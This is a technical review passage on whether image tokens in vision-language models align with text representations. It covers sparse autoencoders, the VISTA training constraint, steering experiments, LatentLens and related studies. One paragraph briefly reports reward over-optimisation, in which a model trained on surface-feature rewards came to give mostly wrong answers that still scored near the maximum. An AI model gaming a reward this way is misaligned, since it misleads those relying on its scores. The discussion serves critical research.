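Chanin has released SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, including four variants with three seeds each, so a second dictionary already exists for that layer. Training SAEs for the whole model would take more work but is feasible for a small group. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 processor to train an SAE with 73,728 features, so training one for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would take about 13 days on the same processor.

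## Interventions that train or steer image tokens with a fixed dictionary

Ordinary training rewards an adapter for good captions and answers. In VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment), presented at ICML 2026, Kravets and colleagues also rewarded the adapter for producing image tokens that a text SAE could reconstruct with low error. They then added and subtracted SAE directions on selected image tokens to see whether the model's descriptions changed.

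### The training constraint

VISTA trains only the linear adapter. To the usual prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, it adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{x}^\ell) - \mathbf{x}^\ell \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ is the state of an image token at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of constrained layers, the first five. Training passes the SAE error back through the frozen layers to the adapter. The adapter therefore learns to produce vectors that the language model's early layers turn into states the text SAEs can reconstruct. The whole process takes about 200 GPU hours for the smaller language model and 290 for the larger ones.

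The formula has no constant to balance squared error against prediction loss. Only squared error depends on the scale of a model's activations, so the same formula may constrain one language model much more strongly than another.

The choice of five layers is a compromise between matching rate and benchmark performance. Kravets and colleagues tested several sets of layers with DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, measuring the average matching rate and the average score on four benchmarks. The matching rate rose with the number of constrained layers up to a point. Constraining every layer lowered it in the last layers, though it stayed above the unconstrained level. Constraining the first five layers gave the benchmark average closest to that of ordinary training. A full search over layers and models would have taken too much compute, so they used the same five layers everywhere as a rule of thumb.

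### Effects on the measurements and benchmarks

With the constraint, image tokens in all three language models had about the same reconstruction error and active fraction as text tokens, starting at the first layer. For DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, the matching rate roughly tripled on average, and Llama reached about the same level.

The matching rate was 0.63 on familiar kinds of images and 0.58 on 500 images from DomainNet, a collection that includes clipart, sketches and paintings. Kravets and colleagues conclude that the alignment is structural and doesn't depend on the photographs used in training. The result shows that the adapter works on other kinds of pictures, but the encoder may explain much of this because, as they note, DINOv2 already places a sketch of a dog near a photograph of one.

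The effect on the model's abilities varied. The table shows Kravets and colleagues' benchmark average, calculated from the scores they report for all nine pairings. The average gives equal weight to GQA, the F1 score on POPE, LLaVA-Bench, and the total MME score as a percentage of its maximum. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second is for VISTA.

| Language model | DINOv2 | CLIP | I-JEPA |
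|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.5 → 49.4 | 51.5 → 48.3 | 48.2 → 43.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.8 → 55.7 | 57.5 → 52.6 | 52.0 → 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6 → 57.6 | 50.9 → 54.2 | 47.4 → 51.8 |

The constraint barely reduced DINOv2's performance with Gemma, although the 2B result is partly due to the choice of layers, which Kravets and colleagues selected using DINOv2 and that model. Performance fell for CLIP and I-JEPA with both Gemma models. With CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, for example, recall on POPE fell from 74.5% to 62.4% while precision rose from 86.8% to 94.2%, so the model missed more objects that were in the images but reported fewer that weren't.

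Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint strains the limited capacity of small models and can act as a useful regulariser in larger ones. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because CLIP's results fell more with Gemma 2 9B than with the 2B model, while Llama, at 8B, improved with every encoder. The ordinary Llama adapters may have had more room to improve. Small changes in the table may also mean little, because the two research groups' ordinary CLIP adapters differed so much.

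### Optimising a measure and then citing it

The adapter was optimised to reduce reconstruction error in the first five layers, so low error there shows that the training worked but is poor evidence that image tokens have come to resemble text in any deeper sense.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025). As training pushes a measure further, it increasingly selects models whose scores don't match how well they meet the real goal. How bad this gets depends on how these mismatches are distributed, and optimising a measure can still be useful.

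*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a reward based on surface features of its answers. The researchers had designed a separate score to detect over-optimisation of those features. Before training, the model gave both right and wrong answers, with scores from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, almost every answer was wrong and scored near 0.99, so the score no longer distinguished between answers.

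An adapter could lower the SAE's error without making image tokens more like text in the way that matters:

- It could simply produce shorter vectors.
- It could leave out visual details that the dictionary can't express.
- It could move many tokens towards a few vectors that the SAE happens to reconstruct well.

The prediction loss limits the last two, because the model still has to describe the picture. But CLIP's benchmark scores on Gemma are lower, as one would expect if the adapter had discarded some detail.

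VISTA's active fraction is only slightly more independent of the loss than the error is. The loss doesn't include it, but shorter vectors would reduce both it and the error. The loss also leaves out the error after the fifth layer, but those later layers start from a residual stream that the training has already adjusted.

The matching rate is better evidence, because the training used neither the feature descriptions nor the judge. But without a mismatched-image control, it does not rule out that the constraint might only have replaced features that have obscure descriptions with features that have broad ones.

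In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a new sparse encoder shared by images and text. They point out that shared features needn't mean the same thing in both, so they also train each feature to have matching patterns of activity on images and their captions. Measuring this correspondence in VISTA, without training on it, could provide another independent check. For example, one could test whether the "dog" feature is active on the same image-caption pairs when the SAE receives the image as when it receives the caption.

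Steering is VISTA's most independent test of alignment, because training does not reward the model for changing its description when someone adds an SAE direction.

### Removing and replacing objects

For the steering test, Kravets and colleagues took 100 images from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The target object had to cover between 2% and 30% of the picture. The procedure goes as follows:

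1. Use the object's bounding box to find the image tokens that cover it.
2. To remove the object, subtract 10 times its SAE direction from those tokens. To replace it, add 10 times the direction for another object.
3. Repeat this in the first three layers of Gemma, or the first two of Llama, for every token that the model generates.
4. Have a judge model compare the new description with the original description and the image.

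A removal scores 0 if the description still mentions the object. A replacement scores 0 if the new object is missing or the old one is still there. Successful changes score 2, or 1 if the new description includes details that aren't in the picture. The table gives the number of images with each score, followed by the mean. All the VISTA and ordinary adapters in it use Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Encoder | Removal: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean | Replacement: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean |
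|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
| Ordinary adapter | DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary adapter | CLIP | 13 / 20 / 67 | 0.46 | 16 / 6 / 78 | 0.38 |
| VisionSAE, global | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| VisionSAE, object patches only | CLIP | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
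| PatchSAE, object patches only | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |

VisionSAE comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), which trains SAEs on vision-language models such as CLIP. PatchSAE is trained on individual image patches in CLIP, and Kravets and colleagues adapted it for steering. Both methods change the image's representation inside the vision encoder, before it reaches the language model.

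Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA's mean score was 35% higher than the best of these baselines for removal and 47% higher for replacement. The removal gain comes entirely from inventing fewer details, since VISTA removed the object in 96 images and VisionSAE in 95. VISTA's best results use the DINOv2 encoder, while both baselines use CLIP. With CLIP, VISTA scored below every baseline in the table.

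The comparison with an ordinary DINOv2 adapter is more informative because only the constraint differs. The effect is far too large to be explained by sampling error on 100 images.

Replacement is stronger evidence than removal. A removal counts as successful if the description no longer mentions the object, but that could also happen if the change generally damaged the tokens. Subtracting an unrelated or random direction of the same length would test this, but Kravets and colleagues don't report such a control. General damage is a less likely explanation for a successful replacement, because random damage to a cat's patches would hardly ever make the model describe the specific object the researchers chose to insert.

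Removal is also weak evidence of whether the object's feature was active in the first place. If its strength on a token was 3, subtracting 10 leaves −7, a value the SAE can't represent. A more careful test would subtract exactly the strength that the SAE found. The model may also replace the object with something else. In one example, removing a cat from a couch produced a person in a white shirt and red scarf. Kravets and colleagues explain that subtraction leaves a void at those positions, which the language model fills with something plausible.

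They also compared three ways of replacing a cat with a dog in one picture. Steering the image tokens gave a dog on the same couch with the same pillow. Steering the text without an image gave a generic dog in a park, and steering the text tokens with the image present gave a dog playing beside a cat. They present this as direct causal evidence that VISTA changes how the model perceives particular patches. The example illustrates the claim well, but one picture isn't enough to establish it in general. Adding the "dog" direction to background patches across all 100 images would better test whether position matters.

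Most of these results depend on a judge model's judgments about whether descriptions match an image, which features count in the localisation test below, or whether a steered description contains invented details. A word search could check most of the zeros, but the difference between a 1 and a 2 depends on the judge model, as does VISTA's advantage over VisionSAE in removal. Kravets and colleagues don't report how often the model's judgments match people's.

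### Why CLIP steers badly

CLIP's image tokens fit the text SAEs well after training with the constraint, but steering them mostly fails. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to poor localisation. To measure localisation, they took the three strongest features at each layer for 380 COCO images and kept those whose descriptions matched an object in the image. They checked whether the token that most activated each feature lay inside that object's bounding box. The table shows the share of tokens that did, alongside VISTA's mean steering scores.

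| Encoder | Language model | Localisation | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.927 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.918 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma 2 2B | 0.702 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| I-JEPA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| CLIP | Gemma 2 2B | 0.201 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
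| CLIP | Gemma 2 9B | 0.642 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| CLIP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.261 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Replacement scores follow localisation closely. This makes sense because the steering changes only the tokens inside the bounding box. If the model gets its information about the cat from tokens elsewhere, changing the cat's patches will have little effect. When Kravets and colleagues steered all of CLIP's image tokens, the description changed, but the model also invented unrelated details.

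A localisation of 0.201 may be no better than chance. If a typical object's box covers a fifth of the picture, a randomly chosen token would fall inside it 20% of the time. Kravets and colleagues don't give the chance level, which would depend on the objects the judge kept.

They attribute CLIP's result to its training, which matches whole images with captions and does little to preserve local detail. But the same encoder reached 0.642 with Gemma 2 9B, so the adapter and language model must also affect the result. The measure also uses only the strongest activations, and CLIP's come from a handful of tokens that may not be representative of the others.

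Evidence from an ordinary CLIP-based model supports this. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced some of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B with an average image token. They used only pictures in which the model stopped reporting the object once it was painted out, so the background alone wasn't enough to identify it. Replacing the 8% of tokens that covered the object cut correct identification from 58% to 19%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 57%, and replacing the tokens with the longest vectors didn't lower it. CLIP's tokens evidently contain information about the objects they cover, and LLaVA uses it. VISTA's linear adapter may preserve less of this information, since LLaVA-1.5 has a more complex adapter and a retrained language model. Still, a low localisation score for the strongest features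 doesn't show that the tokens covering an object lack information about it.

Steering can also fail because of the feature itself. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B on how well they describe the input that activates them and how strongly they affect the output. Most features scored well on one measure, but few did on both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled SAE steering scores on a standard text benchmark. A feature can therefore be active on the right image patch and have a fitting description, but still have little effect on the output when steered.

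### What steering leaves unknown about ordinary models

Kravets and colleagues describe their results as "causal evidence that visual tokens inhabit the text SAE manifold". For DINOv2 with the constraint, they show only that text directions have roughly the expected effect when added to image tokens. That effect doesn't require the original vector to be a sparse sum of features, because later layers could respond to the added "dog" component even if the rest of the vector were unlike text.

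The results are even less informative about ordinary models. The ordinary DINOv2 adapter's near-zero scores could mean that text directions have no effect on its image tokens, or that the change was too small. The coefficient was 10 in both cases. If the SAE direction has length 1, that turns a vector of length 1,000 by about half a degree at most. If the vectors in ordinary Llama adapters with DINOv2 or CLIP were as long as those Krojer and colleagues measured in a Llama 3 model, that could explain why these adapters failed on all 100 removals and 99 of 100 replacements.

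In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) had to adjust the steering coefficient for each model, trying values from 10 to 60 on PaliGemma 2 and from 0.2 to 1.2 on Idefics3, whose activations have much smaller norms. In one test, they showed PaliGemma 2 10B a yellow-orange image and added the Gemma Scope direction for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. The model's answer shifted to orange, most strongly at a coefficient of 50, and red became the most likely answer above 75. Text directions can therefore steer image tokens without VISTA's constraint, at least in a model whose language model has also been trained on images.

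Their accuracy results are weaker evidence. Adding SAE directions for spatial relations to PaliGemma 2 3B's image tokens raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7% (four more correct answers out of 150), while steering the text tokens instead gave 82.0%. On five other datasets, steering with the difference between average activations on relevant and irrelevant words improved accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 6.0 for SAE directions. An effect on image tokens is therefore not specific to the SAE's dictionary.

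Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested removal in two unconstrained models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP is the closer comparison because its language model stays frozen. From each image token, they subtracted a multiple of its component along the language model's activation for an object's name. When the model had wrongly mentioned an object, this removed it from the caption 83% of the time in InstructBLIP and 86% in LLaVA. For objects that were in the picture, the rates were 16% and 7%.

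The size of this edit scales with the image token, so long vectors can't explain why real objects were hard to remove. The models may represent a real object along several directions, or the activation for its name may not match how it looks very well. Jiang and colleagues also chose their settings for the strongest overall effect, and these may not have been the best for real objects. Their results make it less likely that vector length alone explains why the ordinary adapters failed in VISTA's test. The removal experiments by Batra and colleagues changed only text tokens, so they don't show how image tokens respond.

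A direct test would repeat VISTA's replacements on ordinary adapters, with the coefficient set as a share of each image token's length. If a larger change made the model describe the new object while keeping the rest of the description the same, then text directions could already steer ordinary image tokens. If increasing the change had no effect until the descriptions became incoherent, the constraint probably altered how the image tokens represent objects as well as their length.

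## Comparisons with other ways of reading image tokens

In a frozen Gemma 2 2B, the SAE measurements on image tokens reached the levels seen on text only around layer 18 of 26. Krojer and colleagues used a method without SAEs on 15 other vision-language models and found most image tokens interpretable, usually from the first layer on. If they are right, the poor fit in early layers may come more from the SAEs than from the image tokens.

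### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

The simplest methods describe an activation vector with words from the language model's vocabulary. Embedding comparison ranks the rows of the embedding table by cosine similarity to the vector and returns the closest words. This is a natural check on an adapter, because the adapter's output enters the model at the same point as word embeddings.

The logit lens uses the other end of the model. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the vector at each position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every vocabulary entry a score (a logit) for being the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to $\mathbf{h}^\ell$, the vector after an earlier layer $\ell$, and returns the entries with the highest scores. The tuned lens first corrects the vector with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $\mathbf{b}_\ell$, which researchers train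 separately for each layer:

$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\mathbf{h}^\ell \qquad\qquad \text{tuned lens: } W_U(\mathbf{h}^\ell + A_\ell\mathbf{h}^\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

Training brings the tuned lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction at that position.

The logit lens works poorly in early layers because $W_U$ fits vectors as they are after the last layer. An early vector can hold much information in a different form, and multiplying it by $W_U$ then gives more or less arbitrary words. Venhoff and colleagues chose SAEs partly for this reason, since each layer has its own SAE. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves, the logit lens made less than 25% of image tokens interpretable in the early layers. With the language model OLMo-7B, the share rose to 60–80% at layers 24 and 30.

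The logit lens also shows what the model predicts next, which can differ from what the current token represents. For example, on an image patch containing the word "couch", the logit lens returned "es" and "potato".

The tuned lens, which is meant to correct the mismatch between layers, hardly helped. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million image tokens and tested it on four models. The share of interpretable tokens rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three. A likely reason is that caption training scores only the predicted caption, so the model doesn't have to make sensible predictions at image positions. The tuned lens would then be trained to match poor predictions. This explanation fits the three models in which the logit lens did badly even in late layers. It doesn't fit the fourth, OLMo-7B with CLIP, where the tuned lens raised the interpretable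 share in early layers but lowered it by 31–44 percentage points in the last ones.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, replaces the vocabulary with activations from real phrases:

1. Run 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs, through the language model.
2. Store the words' activation vectors at eight layers, from layer 1 to the end of the network, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer.
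3. Run an image through the vision-language model and take an image token's vector at any layer.
4. Find the five stored vectors, from any of the eight layers, with the highest cosine similarity to it, and return their words and phrases.

For a patch showing part of a clock tower, one close match was the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

For each model and layer, GPT-5 judged 100 patches from 100 images. Its input was the whole image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words without their phrases. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was loosely related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5's agreement with human judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krojer and colleagues made the human judgments themselves, so the kappa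 shows that GPT-5 applied their standard fairly well, but not that other people would share it.

On average across all models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with embedding comparison and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine models with frozen language models, the LatentLens share was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the input.

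Changes to the training made little difference. For OLMo-7B with CLIP, an average of 72.3% of image tokens were interpretable. Using a linear adapter lowered this by 0.2 points and using one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5 points, while training the language model as well raised it by 5.5 points. Image tokens became interpretable in the first layers before the others. After 1,000 of 12,000 training steps, 67% were interpretable at the input and layer 1, but only 17% in deeper layers.

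It is harder to say how much of the 68% is due to chance. The share was about 12% after only 100 training steps, but that may understate the chance level. Krojer and colleagues also trained an adapter only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, and about 38% of its image tokens still counted as interpretable. Their closest words were generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", so the judge evidently accepts broad words fairly often.

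The stored phrases also all describe pictures, while a model's vocabulary includes many word fragments and pieces of computer code. Part of LatentLens's advantage over the older methods could come from having more suitable words to choose from. The mismatched-image control suggested for the SAE matching rate would also measure the chance level for these methods.

A high share of interpretable tokens doesn't mean that the model uses the image tokens well either. Image tokens from DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those from CLIP, although the captions were much worse with DINOv2. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the words LatentLens returns have any bearing on the model's output. They compared the effects of deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

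### The correction for hub neighbours

LatentLens did less well on some of the six ready-made models. It averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to hub neighbours, a few stored text vectors that were closest to most image tokens whatever the picture showed.

They removed the hubs by standardising every dimension $j$ of a vector:

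$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ come from other vectors of the same type, either image tokens or text. With this correction, the interpretable share stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers in the three models with the largest drops. The overall average of 68% doesn't include the correction.

Subtracting separate means from the image tokens and the text also changes what a match means, because it removes the average difference between them. A good match then shows that image tokens differ from one another in much the same way as words do. The image tokens could still lie far from the text vectors, in which case an SAE given their original vectors would reconstruct them badly.

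### Early image tokens resemble text from middle layers

LatentLens searches all eight stored layers at once, so it also shows which layer's text an image token resembles most. For image tokens at the input, the closest text vectors usually came from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16. With OLMo-7B and the image encoder SigLIP, most came from layer 8. Once the image tokens reached about that depth, their closest text vectors came from the same layer as the tokens.

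Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They suggest that the vision encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so its output resembles words that the language model has processed in context. The tokens then change little in the early layers. All six ready-made models showed the same pattern, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap was only to layer 4.

Hub neighbours could account for part of this. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the closest vectors came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer, as would happen if layer 16 contained a few hubs. The November update includes new interpretability scores but no new layer counts, so it would be worth repeating the analysis on standardised vectors.

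### Why LatentLens and a fixed SAE can disagree

The two methods differ in almost every part of the measurement.

| | Fixed SAE | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Text used for comparison | Same layer as the image token | Eight layers |
| Effect of vector length | Changes error and active features | None |
| Requirement for a good fit | Low error, few active features and a fitting description | One fitting word among the five closest |
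| What the judge assesses | Three descriptions against the whole image | Five words against a marked region |
| Main language models | Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B, LLaMA3-8B |

The most important difference may be which layers' text each method compares an image token with. If an image token at layer 1 resembles text from layer 12, LatentLens will find that text. The SAE for layer 1 has only directions that text produces at layer 1, so its error will be high. SAE error would then fall as the token approached layer 12. Both results would be correct, and "late alignment" would mean that image tokens start in a form that the language model normally produces later.

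LatentLens also requires much less similarity to text. At layer 16, the cosine similarities between image tokens and their closest text vectors had two peaks in some models, at 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. Both are well above chance, since the best of several million random directions in 4,096 dimensions would reach only about 0.08. But a vector with a cosine similarity of $c$ explains a share $c^2$ of the token's squared length, so even at 0.4 the closest text vector leaves 84% unexplained. An SAE can combine dozens of features and could explain much more, but a token can have a sensible nearest word and still be mostly unlike text. Krojer and colleagues also found that similarities typically rose with depth, in line with the SAE curves.

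The SAE's low matching rate in early layers probably has more to do with the source of the labels than with differences between the judges. LatentLens takes its words from descriptions of pictures, while early SAE features may mostly describe punctuation or word fragments. The difference in judging should have favored the SAE, because matching a description to the whole image should be easier than matching it to one region.

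The choice of language model can't fully explain the gap between the LatentLens and SAE results. LatentLens made 77% of image tokens interpretable with LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2, but Kravets and colleagues' SAE matching rate stayed low at every depth with DINOv2 and the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. A difference in layers isn't enough to explain the gap either, because it would predict a good SAE fit at some depth. Vector length, already the most likely cause of Llama's poor SAE fit, is a better candidate because LatentLens uses cosine similarity, which ignores length.

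The claim that the two findings are compatible is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. The most direct test would apply middle-layer SAEs to image tokens from early layers. For Gemma 2 2B, one could pass stored image tokens from every layer through all 26 Gemma Scope SAEs. The vectors would first need to be rescaled to the usual length of text activations at the SAE's layer. Text tokens would serve as a control and should fit the SAE for their own layer best.

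The Mid-Layer Leap would explain much of the disagreement if image tokens from layer 1 had a lower FVU, fewer active features and better descriptions with the layer 12 SAE than with the layer 1 SAE. If no SAE fitted these tokens well, one could replace their average vector with that of text and test the SAEs again. If the fit then improved, the main obstacle would be a constant difference between images and text. If it did not, LatentLens's matches probably reflect only a small component shared with text.

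### Images optimised to match a word

A third group compared images and text at the same layer and still found early alignment. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, created images from scratch and checked whether another model could recognise them. For a word such as "Jupiter", the procedure goes as follows:

1. Record the word's activation at one layer and subtract the average activation of 100 other words.
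2. Start from a grey image, and subtract the grey image's average activation from every patch at the same layer.
3. Adjust the image for 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between a weighted average of its patches and the word's vector.
4. Show the finished image to GPT-5 and ask what it depicts.

This kind of optimisation can easily produce meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of one model. To discourage them, Wybitul and colleagues built each image from components at many resolutions and added random shifts and noise. An image that GPT-5 recognises is unlikely to depend only on quirks of the first model.

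They tested more than 100 concepts on Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer.

These figures depend on the question naming the category ("What animal is in the image…"). Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. The hint helps most in small categories. Guessing among the four seasons would be right about 25% of the time, but guessing an animal would be right much less often. Some images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing, and Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many.

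At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to almost zero for most categories, and recovered only partly in later layers. This is roughly the reverse of the SAE curves, but low recognition is weak evidence because the optimisation may have missed a suitable image. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. They did not see this drop in InternVL 3 8B, where they tested only animals.

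A smaller experiment, which is easier to interpret, compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random noise. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word was closer to its own fruit than to the other. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to noise than to either fruit.

Wybitul and colleagues say their finding contradicts the view that alignment appears only in later layers, and they criticise SAE error and sparsity as indirect measures. The criticism is partly fair, though Venhoff and colleagues also checked feature descriptions. The contradiction is weaker than it sounds because Gemma 3's language model was trained on images, while the Gemma 2 model in the SAE study was frozen. Wybitul and colleagues also subtracted a baseline from both sides, so their result concerns differences between concepts, not any constant gap between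 images and text.

The comparison used the same layer for both methods, so the Mid-Layer Leap can't explain why the other method succeeded where the SAEs failed. The baselines, the insensitivity to length and Gemma 3's training on images are all better explanations.

### Recognising an entity too late

None of these comparisons shows whether early layers can use an image token as they would use a word. Factual questions can help test this, because language models appear to look up many facts in their early MLP layers, at the tokens that name the subject. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 vision-language models questions about things in Wikipedia images, such as which country a glacier is in. They kept only images whose subject the model could name, then asked the underlying language model the same questions with the name in text. For models trained on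 images from the start, they asked the same model both versions of the questions.

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the image.

| Model | Correct with the name | Correct with the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% |

Venhoff and colleagues think the LLaVA models recognise the subject of an image only after the layers that look up facts about it. They estimated how much each part of the network contributed to correct answers. In the LLaVA models, the early MLPs mattered for names in text but not for images. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they mattered for both.

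They then took questions that a LLaVA model answered wrongly but its language model answered correctly, and copied the language model's early MLP outputs into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions and 13% when they moved the image tokens' own later states back to earlier layers.

The 35% is good evidence that the LLaVA models lack something that early MLPs normally supply. But those outputs come from a model that was given the name, so they may already contain the answer. The result for the image tokens' own states is more puzzling. If late recognition were the only problem, moving a later state back should help more than copying to random positions. Early MLPs may need input that resembles early-layer text, which a later state doesn't. Image tokens that start out resembling middle-layer text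 would have the same problem.

Probes gave similar results. Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed. Accuracy was poor in the LLaVA models' early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones, while in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was high throughout. But the classifiers were applied to the question's tokens, not the image tokens, so they show when information about the object reaches the text. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of LatentLens, which made more than half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens interpretable.

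Venhoff and colleagues also report that the adapter's outputs in three LLaVA models are nearly at right angles to the word embeddings, with average absolute cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.08. This is weak evidence of misalignment, because most words have nothing to do with a given patch and the average would be low even if every image token lay close to the right word. Even the lowest reported average is about five times the 0.012 expected from random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

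Asking the models to describe the image before answering often narrowed the gap. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above its language model's 45% with the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28% to 37%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one percentage point. A description puts the subject's name into text, where the early layers can process it as usual.

### Training SAEs on image activations

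Researchers can also train a new dictionary on image tokens instead of testing them with a text dictionary. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B on a mixture of image and text tokens. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a second SAE that takes the first one's feature directions as input and groups them, for example putting "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle".

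| | Text SAE on a frozen model | *Line of Sight* | *SAE++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training | Adapter only | SAEs with 32,000 features, on 1.5 billion tokens | Two linked SAEs for each of three models |
| Coverage | Every layer of Gemma 2 2B | Layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 | One layer per model |
| Labelling | Existing descriptions from text | People compared image and text examples for a sample of features | Automatic score for how similar the images within a group are |

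A published text SAE requires by far the fewest computing resources of the three methods. LatentLens needs only about two hours of GPU time and 26 gigabytes of storage per language model. Keeping only 1% of the stored vectors reduces storage to about 250 megabytes, and in a test on three models, it lowered the interpretable share only from 72% to 67%.

A newly trained SAE can include visual features that text never produces. Rajaram and colleagues constructed directions that made LLaVA-NeXT report one kind of object as another, and 20 SAE features reproduced most of the effect. Replacing the image tokens' activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered benchmark scores only slightly. Replacing the activations at all tokens lowered scores to near chance because the SAE covered text poorly, probably because its training text was mostly captions and the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions.

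In the later layers, the human raters found more features with the same meaning in images and text, which agrees with the results from the text SAEs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also reports shared features in LLaVA-1.5, but describes this evidence as qualitative and preliminary.

Two other experiments by Rajaram and colleagues are relevant to text dictionaries. In the first, they made steering directions from the names of two object classes and added them to image tokens. These text directions worked no better than random ones, while directions made from images worked well. The text directions came from single words, so better ones might have worked, as SAE directions did in PaliGemma 2.

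In the second, they set all image tokens to zero at one layer. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 of 32 barely affected their coherence. If Gemma 2 2B also extracts the information it uses from image tokens before its halfway point, their convergence with text at layer 18 happens too late to affect its answers much. However, coherent descriptions can still be wrong, so measuring coherence could miss some of the damage.

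*SAE++* has less to do with how a language model represents images, because Zhao and colleagues trained their SAEs for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 on the vision encoder, before the image reaches the language model. Only the SAE for LLaVA-1.5-13B was trained on the language model, at layer 39. Its groups were more coherent than those of the best alternative on all four image datasets, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.97 versus 0.75 to 0.96. The score compares only images, so a coherent group needn't correspond to anything in text.

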